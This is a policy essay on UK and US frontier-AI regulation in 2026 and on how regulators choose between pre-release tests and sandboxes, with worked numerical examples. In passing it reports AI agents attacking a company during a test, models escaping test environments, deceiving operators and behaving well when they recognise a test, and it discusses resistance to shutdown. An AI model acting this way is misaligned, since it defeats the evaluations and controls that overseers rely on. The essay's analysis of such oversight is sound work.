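On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told another committee of MPs that AI was approaching a tipping point at which systems could build themselves without human control, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and he wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. One of its four principles is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. He offered AISI's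 help to AI companies and other countries.

Burnham promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mostly deals with organisations that could be attacked. It would set tougher security rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, and make them report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would help a hospital prepare for an attack by an AI agent, but it wouldn't give anyone the right to test the agent's model first.

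So far the British government has relied mainly on funding. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an extra £120 million for AISI in the October budget. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. In late November, a cyberattack led the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was still under way. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) notes that the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, had called for more international cooperation on testing new models the week before.

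Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* suggest motives beyond the government's stated concerns. Andrew McDonald of Politico thinks Downing Street feels it has to show that it is in control of the issue. Robert Booth of The Guardian expects Burnham to present Britain as a broker between larger powers. Tom Ough of UnHerd credits the cyberattack and a letter from AISI, and thinks Burnham took too long. All of these could be true, but they explain why Burnham is talking about AI more than why he has no bill.

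Part of the answer may be disagreement within the government, which Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Another part is probably dependence on American companies. Britain could make access for AISI a condition of selling a model there, but developers could then release their models later in Britain than elsewhere. The White House might object too, judging by this autumn's dispute over AISI's access. Ministers also have an economic reason to stay on good terms with developers, because the MPs' committee thinks Britain's skill at testing AI could become a major export industry. A law might help that industry, though, because companies buy more testing when the law requires it.

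### The United States from March to December

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a four-page policy framework with 27 recommendations to Congress. Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, and David Sacks, then its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, prepared the framework, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The White House asked for regulatory sandboxes, which Mondaq's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* describes as a way to promote American innovation. It opposed creating a new federal AI regulator and preferred existing regulators and industry-led standards.

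The framework also asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", while leaving states free to enforce general laws that protect children and consumers. Overriding state laws had already proved hard. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that senators voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws, and that more than 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in March 2026 to object to his administration's interference. Companies would have gained from both the sandboxes and fewer state rules, so it is hard to know how much the White House cared about what regulators would learn from the sandboxes.

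Even the Republican draft law that accompanied this push, proposed by Senator Marsha Blackburn, would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems for severe risks. Lennett thinks it was meant to appease state and other lawmakers who worried about losing their own safety rules.

In June, the White House set up its own voluntary tests of AI models' hacking ability through Executive Order 14409. Officials finished the framework for the tests in August but kept it secret. The order may have dealt with hacking partly because Mythos Preview had recently succeeded on AISI's simulated network, although this is a guess based on the timing.

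In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which proposed regular audits of frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Obernolte and Trahan also introduced the FRONTIER Act that summer, and it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would cover models that a company uses only internally, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test that summer.

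That attack and AI executives' calls in September for a slowdown did not change Trump's position. WLRN reports that he wrote that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that he also said existing powers to regulate and prosecute technology companies were adequate. The government can prosecute a company after an attack, but it has no general right to examine a model beforehand.

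On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. It leaves room for later regulation but relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors (Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that would consult groups including AI companies, consumers and religious organisations (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

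The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. One purpose of the controls is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, the problem that caused the summer's incidents. But each company hires its own auditor, and the accord has no legal penalty for a bad result.

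Some companies want the government to do more testing. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give more money and support to CAISSI, the government's underfunded testing centre. OpenAI may sincerely want better tests, but it would also find one competent federal tester easier to deal with than several states with different rules.

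### What Congress might require

Senators from both parties spent much of 2026 discussing mandatory rules. According to Reuters, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, negotiated with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar over requiring developers to take reasonable precautions against harm. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof of compliance and send government auditors to test the models. Opponents blocked another Senate bill that would have given the government access to new models 45 days before release, longer than the voluntary period under Executive Order 14409.

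On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISSI, would set standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, government and independent testers would examine the models continuously, and auditors would check that developers had met the standards before release. Developers would have to give testers the access they need and report serious incidents.

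An aide said national security experts might test whether a model could help to design a biological or nuclear weapon, while independent testers might examine whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This division is sensible because only the government can share classified weapons knowledge with its testers, while companies such as Apollo Research already specialise in testing for deception. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the framework has no legislative text yet and leaves enforcement open, though enforcement could include civil or criminal penalties.

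Earlier in 2026, Cantwell supported a much milder approach, co-sponsoring a bill for voluntary standards. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* describes a plan, supported by industry and AI safety advocacy groups, to evaluate AI systems using government laboratories. In July she cited the attack on Hugging Face when she argued that federal agencies must lead the testing and that self-certification was not enough (EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). Her proposals seem to have become stricter in response to events.

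Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Large developers would have to test their models and submit to regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours. The main difference between the proposals is that, under Anthropic's, the government could block a model only in extreme cases and with a judge's permission.

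| Proposal | Who could stop a release | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | The government, with federal courts involved | Still under discussion in September |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape |
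| Cantwell's framework | Not settled | Not settled, but audits must come before release |
| White House accord | The company itself | Its own judgement |

A secretary can act quickly but might use the power against a company the president dislikes. A judge offers protection against that but needs evidence, and evidence about a danger that hasn't happened yet is always open to dispute. Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it, is clear about the size of the harm but not its probability. One judge might find that a 2% chance of a $10 billion attack is a foreseeable risk, and another might dismiss it as speculation. A better rule would let the secretary delay a release for a week or two while a judge considers the evidence. Anthropic has an interest in making its own models hard to block, so its draft should be read closely, but that interest doesn't make its argument for judicial review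 wrong.

The November elections improved the prospects for compulsory rules. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But a bill needs either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. With 259 and 56 seats, Democrats would need the votes of at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to reach that majority.

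Democrats could instead offer the White House something it wants. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that they align their proposals with the March framework on issues such as protecting children and limiting electricity costs, the Associated Press reports. He thinks it may be hard, though, to do that and still satisfy their own voters. Such a deal could include the sandboxes the White House has requested, since waivers for ordinary products would do little harm to frontier safety if Congress kept the tests for frontier models separate.

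A deal would also have to settle what happens to state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law must replace the states' rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Companies would still face different rules in different states, but a weak federal test could not override a stronger state one. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and she may go ahead without him.

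### Where the sides disagree

Those who want compulsory tests argue that developers shouldn't judge their own products. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University told senators in July that the government employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts who could help to test models before release. He said the country doesn't accept paperwork as the answer to massive safety and security concerns in any other field. But a law can require tests without providing anyone able to run them, and a compulsory review by an agency as short of money as CAISSI could easily become more paperwork.

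Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that the science of testing is new, and that developers share more with a government that isn't about to punish them. Voluntary testing has produced some of the best evidence so far, including AISI's results for Mythos Preview. But it depends on developers' goodwill, and AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 a few months later. A voluntary system is probably good enough for learning how to test, but not for stopping a developer that would rather not know what tests would find.

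Supporters of sandboxes and waivers mostly worry about old rules that keep useful products off the market, and they can hold that view without opposing tests of frontier models. Cruz, who wrote the SANDBOX Act, told reporters in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In October he favoured a role for "independent judges" in AI safety. These positions are consistent if the waivers apply to products such as a program that fills in medical forms, and the judges review models that could attack a hospital. They would conflict if a frontier developer could use a waiver to avoid the judges.

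Some people trust neither approach. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the attempt to build superintelligence to Russian roulette. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency exists. The group Irreplaceable campaigns to halt all frontier development, and its director says a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. On this view, a test before release comes too late because the dangerous system already exists, and a supervised trial would only bring it closer to the public.

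If supporters of a ban are right about the danger, testing and sandboxes are both too weak, but a ban would also need tests. According to Crowell & Moring, the Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence partly by whether a system can speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. To enforce the ban, someone would have to measure those abilities, preferably before a developer had finished training the model. They would face the same problems with weak elicitation and evaluation awareness as any other tester, and a mistake could do more harm, whether it led them to ban a safe system or allow a dangerous one.

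## How to choose, with worked examples

A regulator can usually choose between tests and a sandbox by answering five questions in this order:

1. Is the doubt about the system or about the law?
2. Can anyone contain the harm and reverse it?
3. Can testers measure the danger before the public meets the system?
4. Would guidance alone be enough?
5. Does the regulator have the staff and the access?

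Question 1 shows which approach could help, and questions 2 and 3 show whether a trial would be safe. Staff and access come last because a regulator that starts from its budget will tend to choose what it already knows how to do.

### The system or the law

A regulator can work out whether its doubt is about the system or the law by imagining that it knows exactly how the system behaves. If it would then know what to do, its doubt is about the system and it needs tests. If it still couldn't say what the law required, even perfect tests wouldn't help. Breaking into a hospital's computers is clearly illegal, so the doubt about a hacking model is what it can do. With the program that ranks job applicants, a regulator could know every error rate and still not know how much human oversight is enough.

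Many products raise both doubts, and the regulator should then write down separate questions about the law and about safety. Otherwise people may treat a good answer about the law as evidence that the product is safe. Doubts about the users, such as whether recruiters keep using their own judgement, call for a trial.

The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) describes sandboxes as a way to deal with legal barriers. A rule may prohibit the product, make compliance too expensive, or leave the firm unsure what it must do. A sandbox won't solve a firm's lack of money, skilled staff or good ideas.

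### Containing, reversing and measuring harm

Harm can be contained and still be irreversible. If a diagnostic device misses a cancer during a trial, only that patient suffers, but switching the device off to prevent more mistakes won't recover the months the patient lost.

Testers can measure a danger before release if they can name it, build a task that provokes it, and say which result would stop the release. They can do this fairly well for hacking, but not for a slow decline in recruiters' judgement. The regulator should also ask whether any result would change its decision, because a test wastes money if the regulator would allow the release whatever the result.

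| | Testers can measure the danger | Testers cannot measure the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can contain and reverse the harm | Either approach can work, so compare the costs | Use a sandbox |
| Nobody can contain or reverse the harm | Test first | Hold back the release |

Developers will dislike the bottom right cell, and they can fairly object that it might keep a useful system off the market for years. The regulator should therefore say what evidence would change its mind and help pay for research that could produce it. But a trial isn't a reasonable way to get that evidence if it could itself do the damage.

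### Guidance, staff and access

An advice centre, or better contact with firms, may solve the problem without a sandbox. A regulator can check this at little expense by asking an applicant for its hardest legal questions and trying to answer them in writing. If the regulator's lawyers can answer eight out of ten within a month, the sandbox should cover only the other two.

The regulator should also count its staff before it commits to anything. Suppose it has six people who each work 220 days a year, and supervising one sandbox trial takes 150 days of staff time. It can run eight trials a year, and if it admits 12 firms, it will supervise them badly. For testing, access is often a harder problem than staffing, because even a large team can't test a version of the model that the developer withholds.

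### The OECD's conditions

The OECD has its own checklist for regulators considering a sandbox. It says they should not launch one, at least for now, if the answer to any of the first four questions is no. The last row combines two further conditions.

| The OECD's question | What a regulator can do if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the regulator have authority over the product and the power to grant an exemption? | Ask legislators for the power, or offer guidance without an exemption |
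| Do enough firms and members of the public support the idea? | Consult more widely, since a sandbox that only one firm wants may end up serving only that firm |
| Will the technology be ready at about the time the rules could change? | Wait, or choose a more mature product |
| Do the benefits justify the risks and the cost, and is the exemption in the public interest? | Set up an advice centre, or do nothing |
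| Is a legal barrier really the problem, and is a live trial necessary? | Write guidance or standards, or change the rule in the ordinary way |

The OECD recommends sandboxes mainly for products at levels 7 to 9 of the nine-level technology readiness scale, roughly from a prototype that works in realistic conditions to a proven product. It says this depends a lot on the situation. A regulator should also know whether, depending on the result, it could legally prohibit the product, approve it under the existing rules, or approve it with changes to the product or the rules. If it has no power to do any of these, it can't act on the trial's results, however informative they are.

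The checklist works well for payment apps and similar products. It is weaker for dangerous AI because it combines risk, benefit and cost in a single question. A regulator could answer yes for a product with large expected benefits without asking whether any harm would stay inside the trial. This is why containment comes early in the five questions above.

### Why reversibility matters so much

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a similar problem for a whole economy, where society must decide how fast to adopt a new technology that might turn out to be harmful. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". Sectors that use it then suffer damage, and some can't go back to the old technology. The damage grows with the technology's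 power, because a more capable tool can do more harm when misused.

Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40.

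A sector should adopt the new technology once the gain is larger than the expected loss:

gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss from being trapped

Here μ is the current chance that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. At the start, their product is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year. A sector that would lose 1,000 if trapped should therefore wait until it would gain more than 5 a year from the new technology. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and each could adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one.

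Adoption should therefore start slowly, in the sectors where the technology could do least damage, and speed up later. In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The better technology spreads more slowly because it would also do more damage in a disaster, and a short delay loses little compared with a long and much richer future. By the paper's formula, the safest sectors would switch sooner at the higher rate, after about 9 years instead of 18, so the extra delay falls on the riskier ones. The result also reverses where the damage is smaller than the benefit.

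The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk from AI, and they ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution. The lesson for regulators is that irreversible harm justifies waiting even if the technology is probably safe.

Firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since the uses that harm society most can be very profitable. A uniform tax across sectors can slow adoption but can't correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can always improve on doing nothing by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, but it involves no trial or supervision, so it is closer to a temporary ban on some uses.

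Their case for delay relies on the assumption that society learns about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines what happens if people can discover harms only by using the technology. Suppose it brings a benefit of 1 a year for two years, and has a 30% chance of also doing damage of 5 a year. Adopting it everywhere loses 0.5 on average in the first year:

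1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5

But by the end of that year everyone knows whether the technology is harmful. If society can switch it off when it is harmful, the second year is worth 0.7 on average, because there is a 70% chance that the technology is safe and stays in use. The two-year total is +0.2, so the first year's loss was worth taking in order to learn. If nobody can switch it off, the second year loses another 0.5 and the total is −1.

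Tests are a kind of lab learning, and a sandbox is learning by use on a small scale, so the choice between them depends heavily on how much a small trial can reveal. In Gans's model, the chance of noticing the harm equals the share of society that uses the technology, so a trial with 1% of society would have a 1% chance of revealing it. A small trial reveals much more in the model of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They recommend that the regulator either allow a release or require a limited trial, then use the results to decide whether to allow a wider release. In their model, this works even if developers are too optimistic and the regulator doesn't know developers' private beliefs, whereas a tax on expected harm would generally fail.

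Guerreiro and colleagues assume, though, that a trial with 1% of users causes 1% of the external harm that a full release would. That is reasonable for an app that gives bad advice, but not for a model that can attack people who never used it. The next example drops this assumption.

### An example in numbers

Suppose a new AI system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it is worth +100 if it is safe and −2,000 if it is dangerous. These numbers are all invented, and the units could be millions of euros. The regulator can require a test, a sandbox trial, or a test followed by a trial if the system passes.

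| | Test | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 5 | 10 |
| Users exposed | None | 1% |
| Dangerous systems caught | 80% | 95% |
| Safe systems wrongly failed | 10% | 5% |

The errors are independent, so a system that fools the test is no more likely than another dangerous system to fool the sandbox.

**Release without checks.** The expected value is the average result, weighted by the probabilities:

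0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110

Never releasing the system is worth 0, so an unchecked release is worse than a ban.

**Test alone.** Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous. The test passes 810 of the safe ones and 20 of the dangerous ones, or 81% and 2% of the total:

0.81 × 100 − 0.02 × 2,000 − 5 = 36

With a sandbox alone, a safe system is worth 1 during the trial, because it reaches 1% of users. It then has a 95% chance of release, which is worth 100, so its average value is 1 + 0.95 × 100 = 96.

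For a dangerous system, let q be the chance that it does its full harm of 2,000 during the trial. Otherwise it does 1% of that harm, or 20. It then has a 5% chance of passing and doing the full 2,000 after release, which adds 100 on average and makes 120 in total. The expected value is:

0.9 × 96 − 0.1 × [2,000q + 120 × (1 − q)] − 10 = 64.4 − 188q

**Test, then sandbox.** Only the 83% of systems that pass the test go on to the trial, so the trial costs 8.3 on average:

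0.81 × 96 − 0.02 × [2,000q + 120 × (1 − q)] − 5 − 8.3 = 62.1 − 37.6q

The best choice depends on q:

| q | Test alone | Sandbox alone | Test, then sandbox | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 64.4 | 62.1 | Sandbox alone |
| 5% | 36 | 55.0 | 60.2 | Both |
| 15% | 36 | 36.2 | 56.4 | Both |
| 30% | 36 | 8.0 | 50.8 | Both |
| 50% | 36 | −29.6 | 43.3 | Both |
| 80% | 36 | −86.0 | 32.0 | Test alone |

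The regulator can find where one choice overtakes another by setting their values equal. The sandbox alone matches the test alone when 64.4 − 188q = 36, which gives q = 28.4 ÷ 188, or about 15%. By the same method, doing both is better than the sandbox alone when q is above about 2%, and better than the test alone when q is below about 69%.

In this example, the sandbox is more accurate than the test because it catches more dangerous systems and wrongly fails fewer safe ones. But the test is the better choice once q is above 15%, because the sandbox finds dangerous systems by letting them cause harm. Above about 34%, using the sandbox alone is worse than a ban. Running the test first removes 80 of the 100 dangerous systems before they reach anyone, which cuts the harm from a badly contained trial by four fifths.

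Above 69%, a trial no longer protects many people, because a dangerous system will probably do its full harm before anyone can stop it. The trial then mostly adds cost and wrongly fails some safe systems.

### What the example leaves out

Nobody will know q exactly, but running both the test and the trial is the best choice over a wide range of values. A regulator that can only place q between 5% and 50% can therefore choose both. It needs a more careful estimate if q might be close to zero or if the test and the trial would cost much more than assumed here.

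The other guesses can matter more. If the test caught fewer than 62% of dangerous systems instead of 80%, releasing everything that passed would be worse than a ban. Weak elicitation or evaluation awareness could easily cause a drop of that size. If the harm were above 3,800 instead of 2,000, releasing everything that passed would again be worse than a ban, even if the test caught 80%. And if the chance of danger were below about 1% instead of 10%, the test would do more harm than good.

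The most doubtful assumption is probably that the test and the sandbox make independent errors. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may also behave well because it recognises a supervised trial. If every dangerous system that got past the sandbox would also get past the test, and no trial did its full harm, 5 dangerous systems in 1,000 would get past both checks instead of 1, and doing both would be best only between about 7% and 61%. Doing both would still be a good choice over most of the range, but less safe than it looks when errors are assumed to be independent.

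If waiting for the trial reduced a safe system's value from 100 to 90, the sandbox alone would be worth about 9 less. But the example also leaves out the value of lessons that help other firms, which could easily be greater than this loss.

The example also adds up gains and losses as if the same people got both, but the developer and its customers may get most of the 100 while strangers suffer most of the 2,000. In an expected value, a one-in-a-million chance of losing two billion also counts the same as a certain loss of 2,000. Many people would reasonably prefer the certain loss if the larger one meant the end of a country's banking system, because some losses are too large to recover from.

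Finally, the regulator in the example decides only once, and the firm never reacts. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a firm that learns about the danger as it develops its technology, knows more than the regulator, and is less worried about harm. They recommend a hard limit on development or deployment, which the regulator raises as it grows more confident and lowers after bad news. Below the limit, the firm is free to act as it likes and pays no extra tax.

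They think a hard limit is especially important when harm is rare and extreme. Each month without a disaster makes the firm slightly more confident, and it keeps going when a regulator with the same information would stop. In a sandbox, this means the number of users should rise only when new evidence justifies it, and a month without a disaster is often very weak evidence.

### Three cases

| | Recruitment tool | Diagnostic device | Frontier model with strong hacking ability |
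|---|---|---|---|
| Main doubt | The law, and how recruiters will use the tool | The system, and how doctors will use it | The system and its safeguards |
| Contain and reverse the harm? | Yes, if the employer keeps every application | Contain, yes; reverse, often not | Neither |
| Measure the danger beforehand? | Partly | Mostly, on stored scans | Partly, in an isolated environment |
| Is guidance enough? | Sometimes | No | No |
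| Staff and access needed | Lawyers, and access to employers | Doctors, statisticians and patient data | Security experts, and the model without its safeguards |
| Choice | A cheap test, then a sandbox | A thorough test, then supervised use | A binding test, then a staged release or none |

#### The recruitment tool

The program that ranks job applicants suits a sandbox well. Its harm stays with the applicants, and the employer can reconsider anyone it wrongly rejected, so q is close to zero. In the example above, the sandbox alone would then be slightly better than a test followed by the sandbox. But the firm can test the program on old applications very cheaply, and the test would be worth doing first if it cost less than about 2.7 instead of 5.

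That test can miss bias. If the employer's past recruiters preferred men, a program that copies their decisions will look accurate. Testers should also change one detail at a time, for example by giving the same application a woman's name or adding a career break, and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, the firm should fix the program before it ranks real applicants.

The trial can then concentrate on the recruiters. The regulator might let half of them see the ranking immediately and the other half only after they have read the applications, then compare how often each group disagrees with it. If published guidance already covers the firm's legal questions and other trials have settled the question about recruiters, the firm doesn't need a sandbox place.

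#### The diagnostic device

Suppose a company has software that looks for lung cancer on chest scans. Its mistakes affect one patient at a time, but a missed cancer can kill. Thorough testing should come first, partly because a test can include far more cancers than a trial.

If one patient in 200 has cancer, a trial with 2,000 patients will include about ten cancers. Software that misses 5% of cancers would have about a 60% chance of finding all ten. Testers with a collection of stored scans could instead choose 200 that show cancer. If the software missed ten of them, its true miss rate would probably be between about 2% and 9%. They should use scans from several hospitals, because software often does worse on machines and patients it wasn't trained on.

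*Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that governments will have to change many laws to get the benefits of medical AI, and that a sandbox is often easier than a new statute. It points out that some systems diagnose more reliably than doctors in controlled experiments. That is a good reason to get such software to patients quickly, but it doesn't show that the software will do as well in a busy clinic or that doctors will know when to overrule it.

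After the test, a hospital can use the software under supervision, with a doctor reading each scan before seeing the software's answer. The doctor then catches many of the software's mistakes, and the regulator learns how often the software is right when the doctor is wrong. Later, the doctor can see the scan and the software's answer together, which is closer to how the hospital will use the software in practice. The medical device regulator should lead the trial because it has medical staff, which an AI authority usually lacks.

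#### The frontier model

A sandbox is a poor fit for a frontier model with strong hacking ability, because it can't contain the harm the model could do. The OECD's question about timing also counts against a sandbox, because legislators usually need years to change a rule and the model will be out of date within months.

The regulator should therefore test the model before anyone outside the developer uses it. If testers already know that the model can hack, the remaining question is whether its safeguards work, so they should focus mainly on attacking those.

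The worked example also suggests when to refuse a release. If the harm were 20,000 instead of 2,000, the test alone would be worth −324, and the test followed by a trial would be better than a ban only if q were below about 11%. For a model that could attack outsiders within minutes, a regulator would need strong evidence to accept a q that low. That evidence might include monitoring that has stopped realistic attacks in tests, and a limit on what the first users can ask the model to do.

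If the evidence is good enough, the next step can be a staged release to people who defend computer systems. Guerreiro and colleagues see Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as an example of the limited trial they recommend. It only partly fits their model, because a trial limited to vetted users provides little evidence about misuse. The regulator should therefore base each later stage on new tests of the safeguards as well as on the absence of incidents.

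A ban also does harm, and the figure of 100 used for that harm in the example may be too low. If another country's developer releases a similar model, defenders who never got access will be worse prepared. This is a reason to give defenders early access to a model once it has been tested, but it doesn't justify skipping the test.

### Signs that the choice was wrong

In the worked example, about 83% of systems should pass the test, so the chance that all of the first 40 pass is less than one in a thousand. If they do all pass, either the systems are much safer than the regulator thought or the test is too easy. The regulator can find out which by having a second team with more time and better tools retest a few of the systems.

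About 2.4% of the systems that pass, or roughly one in 50, can be expected to turn out to be dangerous. If five in 50 do, that is a clear sign that the test misses too many dangerous systems. The regulator should then tighten the test and require a trial or a staged release for any system whose harm can be contained.

A testing regime may also address the wrong problem. If developers pass every test but keep asking what a rule means, they need guidance or a sandbox. The same is true if most complaints after release are about how people use the product, for example when doctors stop checking its answers.

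In a sandbox, the most serious warning sign is harm to anyone outside the trial. Even one case with little damage shows that the regulator was wrong about containment, so the regulator should stop the trial and test the system. It should also review every other trial that relies on the same protection.

Other signs take longer to appear. If the first ten exit reports cover questions a lawyer could have settled in an afternoon, an advice centre would be cheaper. If firms keep asking for extensions, they may want the exemption more than the evidence. If firms' reports pile up unread, the regulator has admitted too many firms. The OECD notes that sandboxes usually lead to new guidance and advice, and only rarely to immediate new regulation, so a sandbox hasn't failed just because no law has changed.

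The people who run a scheme are badly placed to notice most of these signs. The OECD suggests an independent evaluator, such as a university, for large or complex sandboxes. An independent evaluator would also be sensible for a testing regime. The evaluator should report on a fixed date to someone with the power to close the scheme.

A regulator that moves from a sandbox to tests can let harmless trials finish while it stops admitting new firms. One that moves from tests to a sandbox should keep the tests until the first trials have shown that the sandbox catches the same problems. Otherwise, if no problems are reported in the first year, the regulator will have no way to tell whether the products are safe or the problems are going unnoticed.
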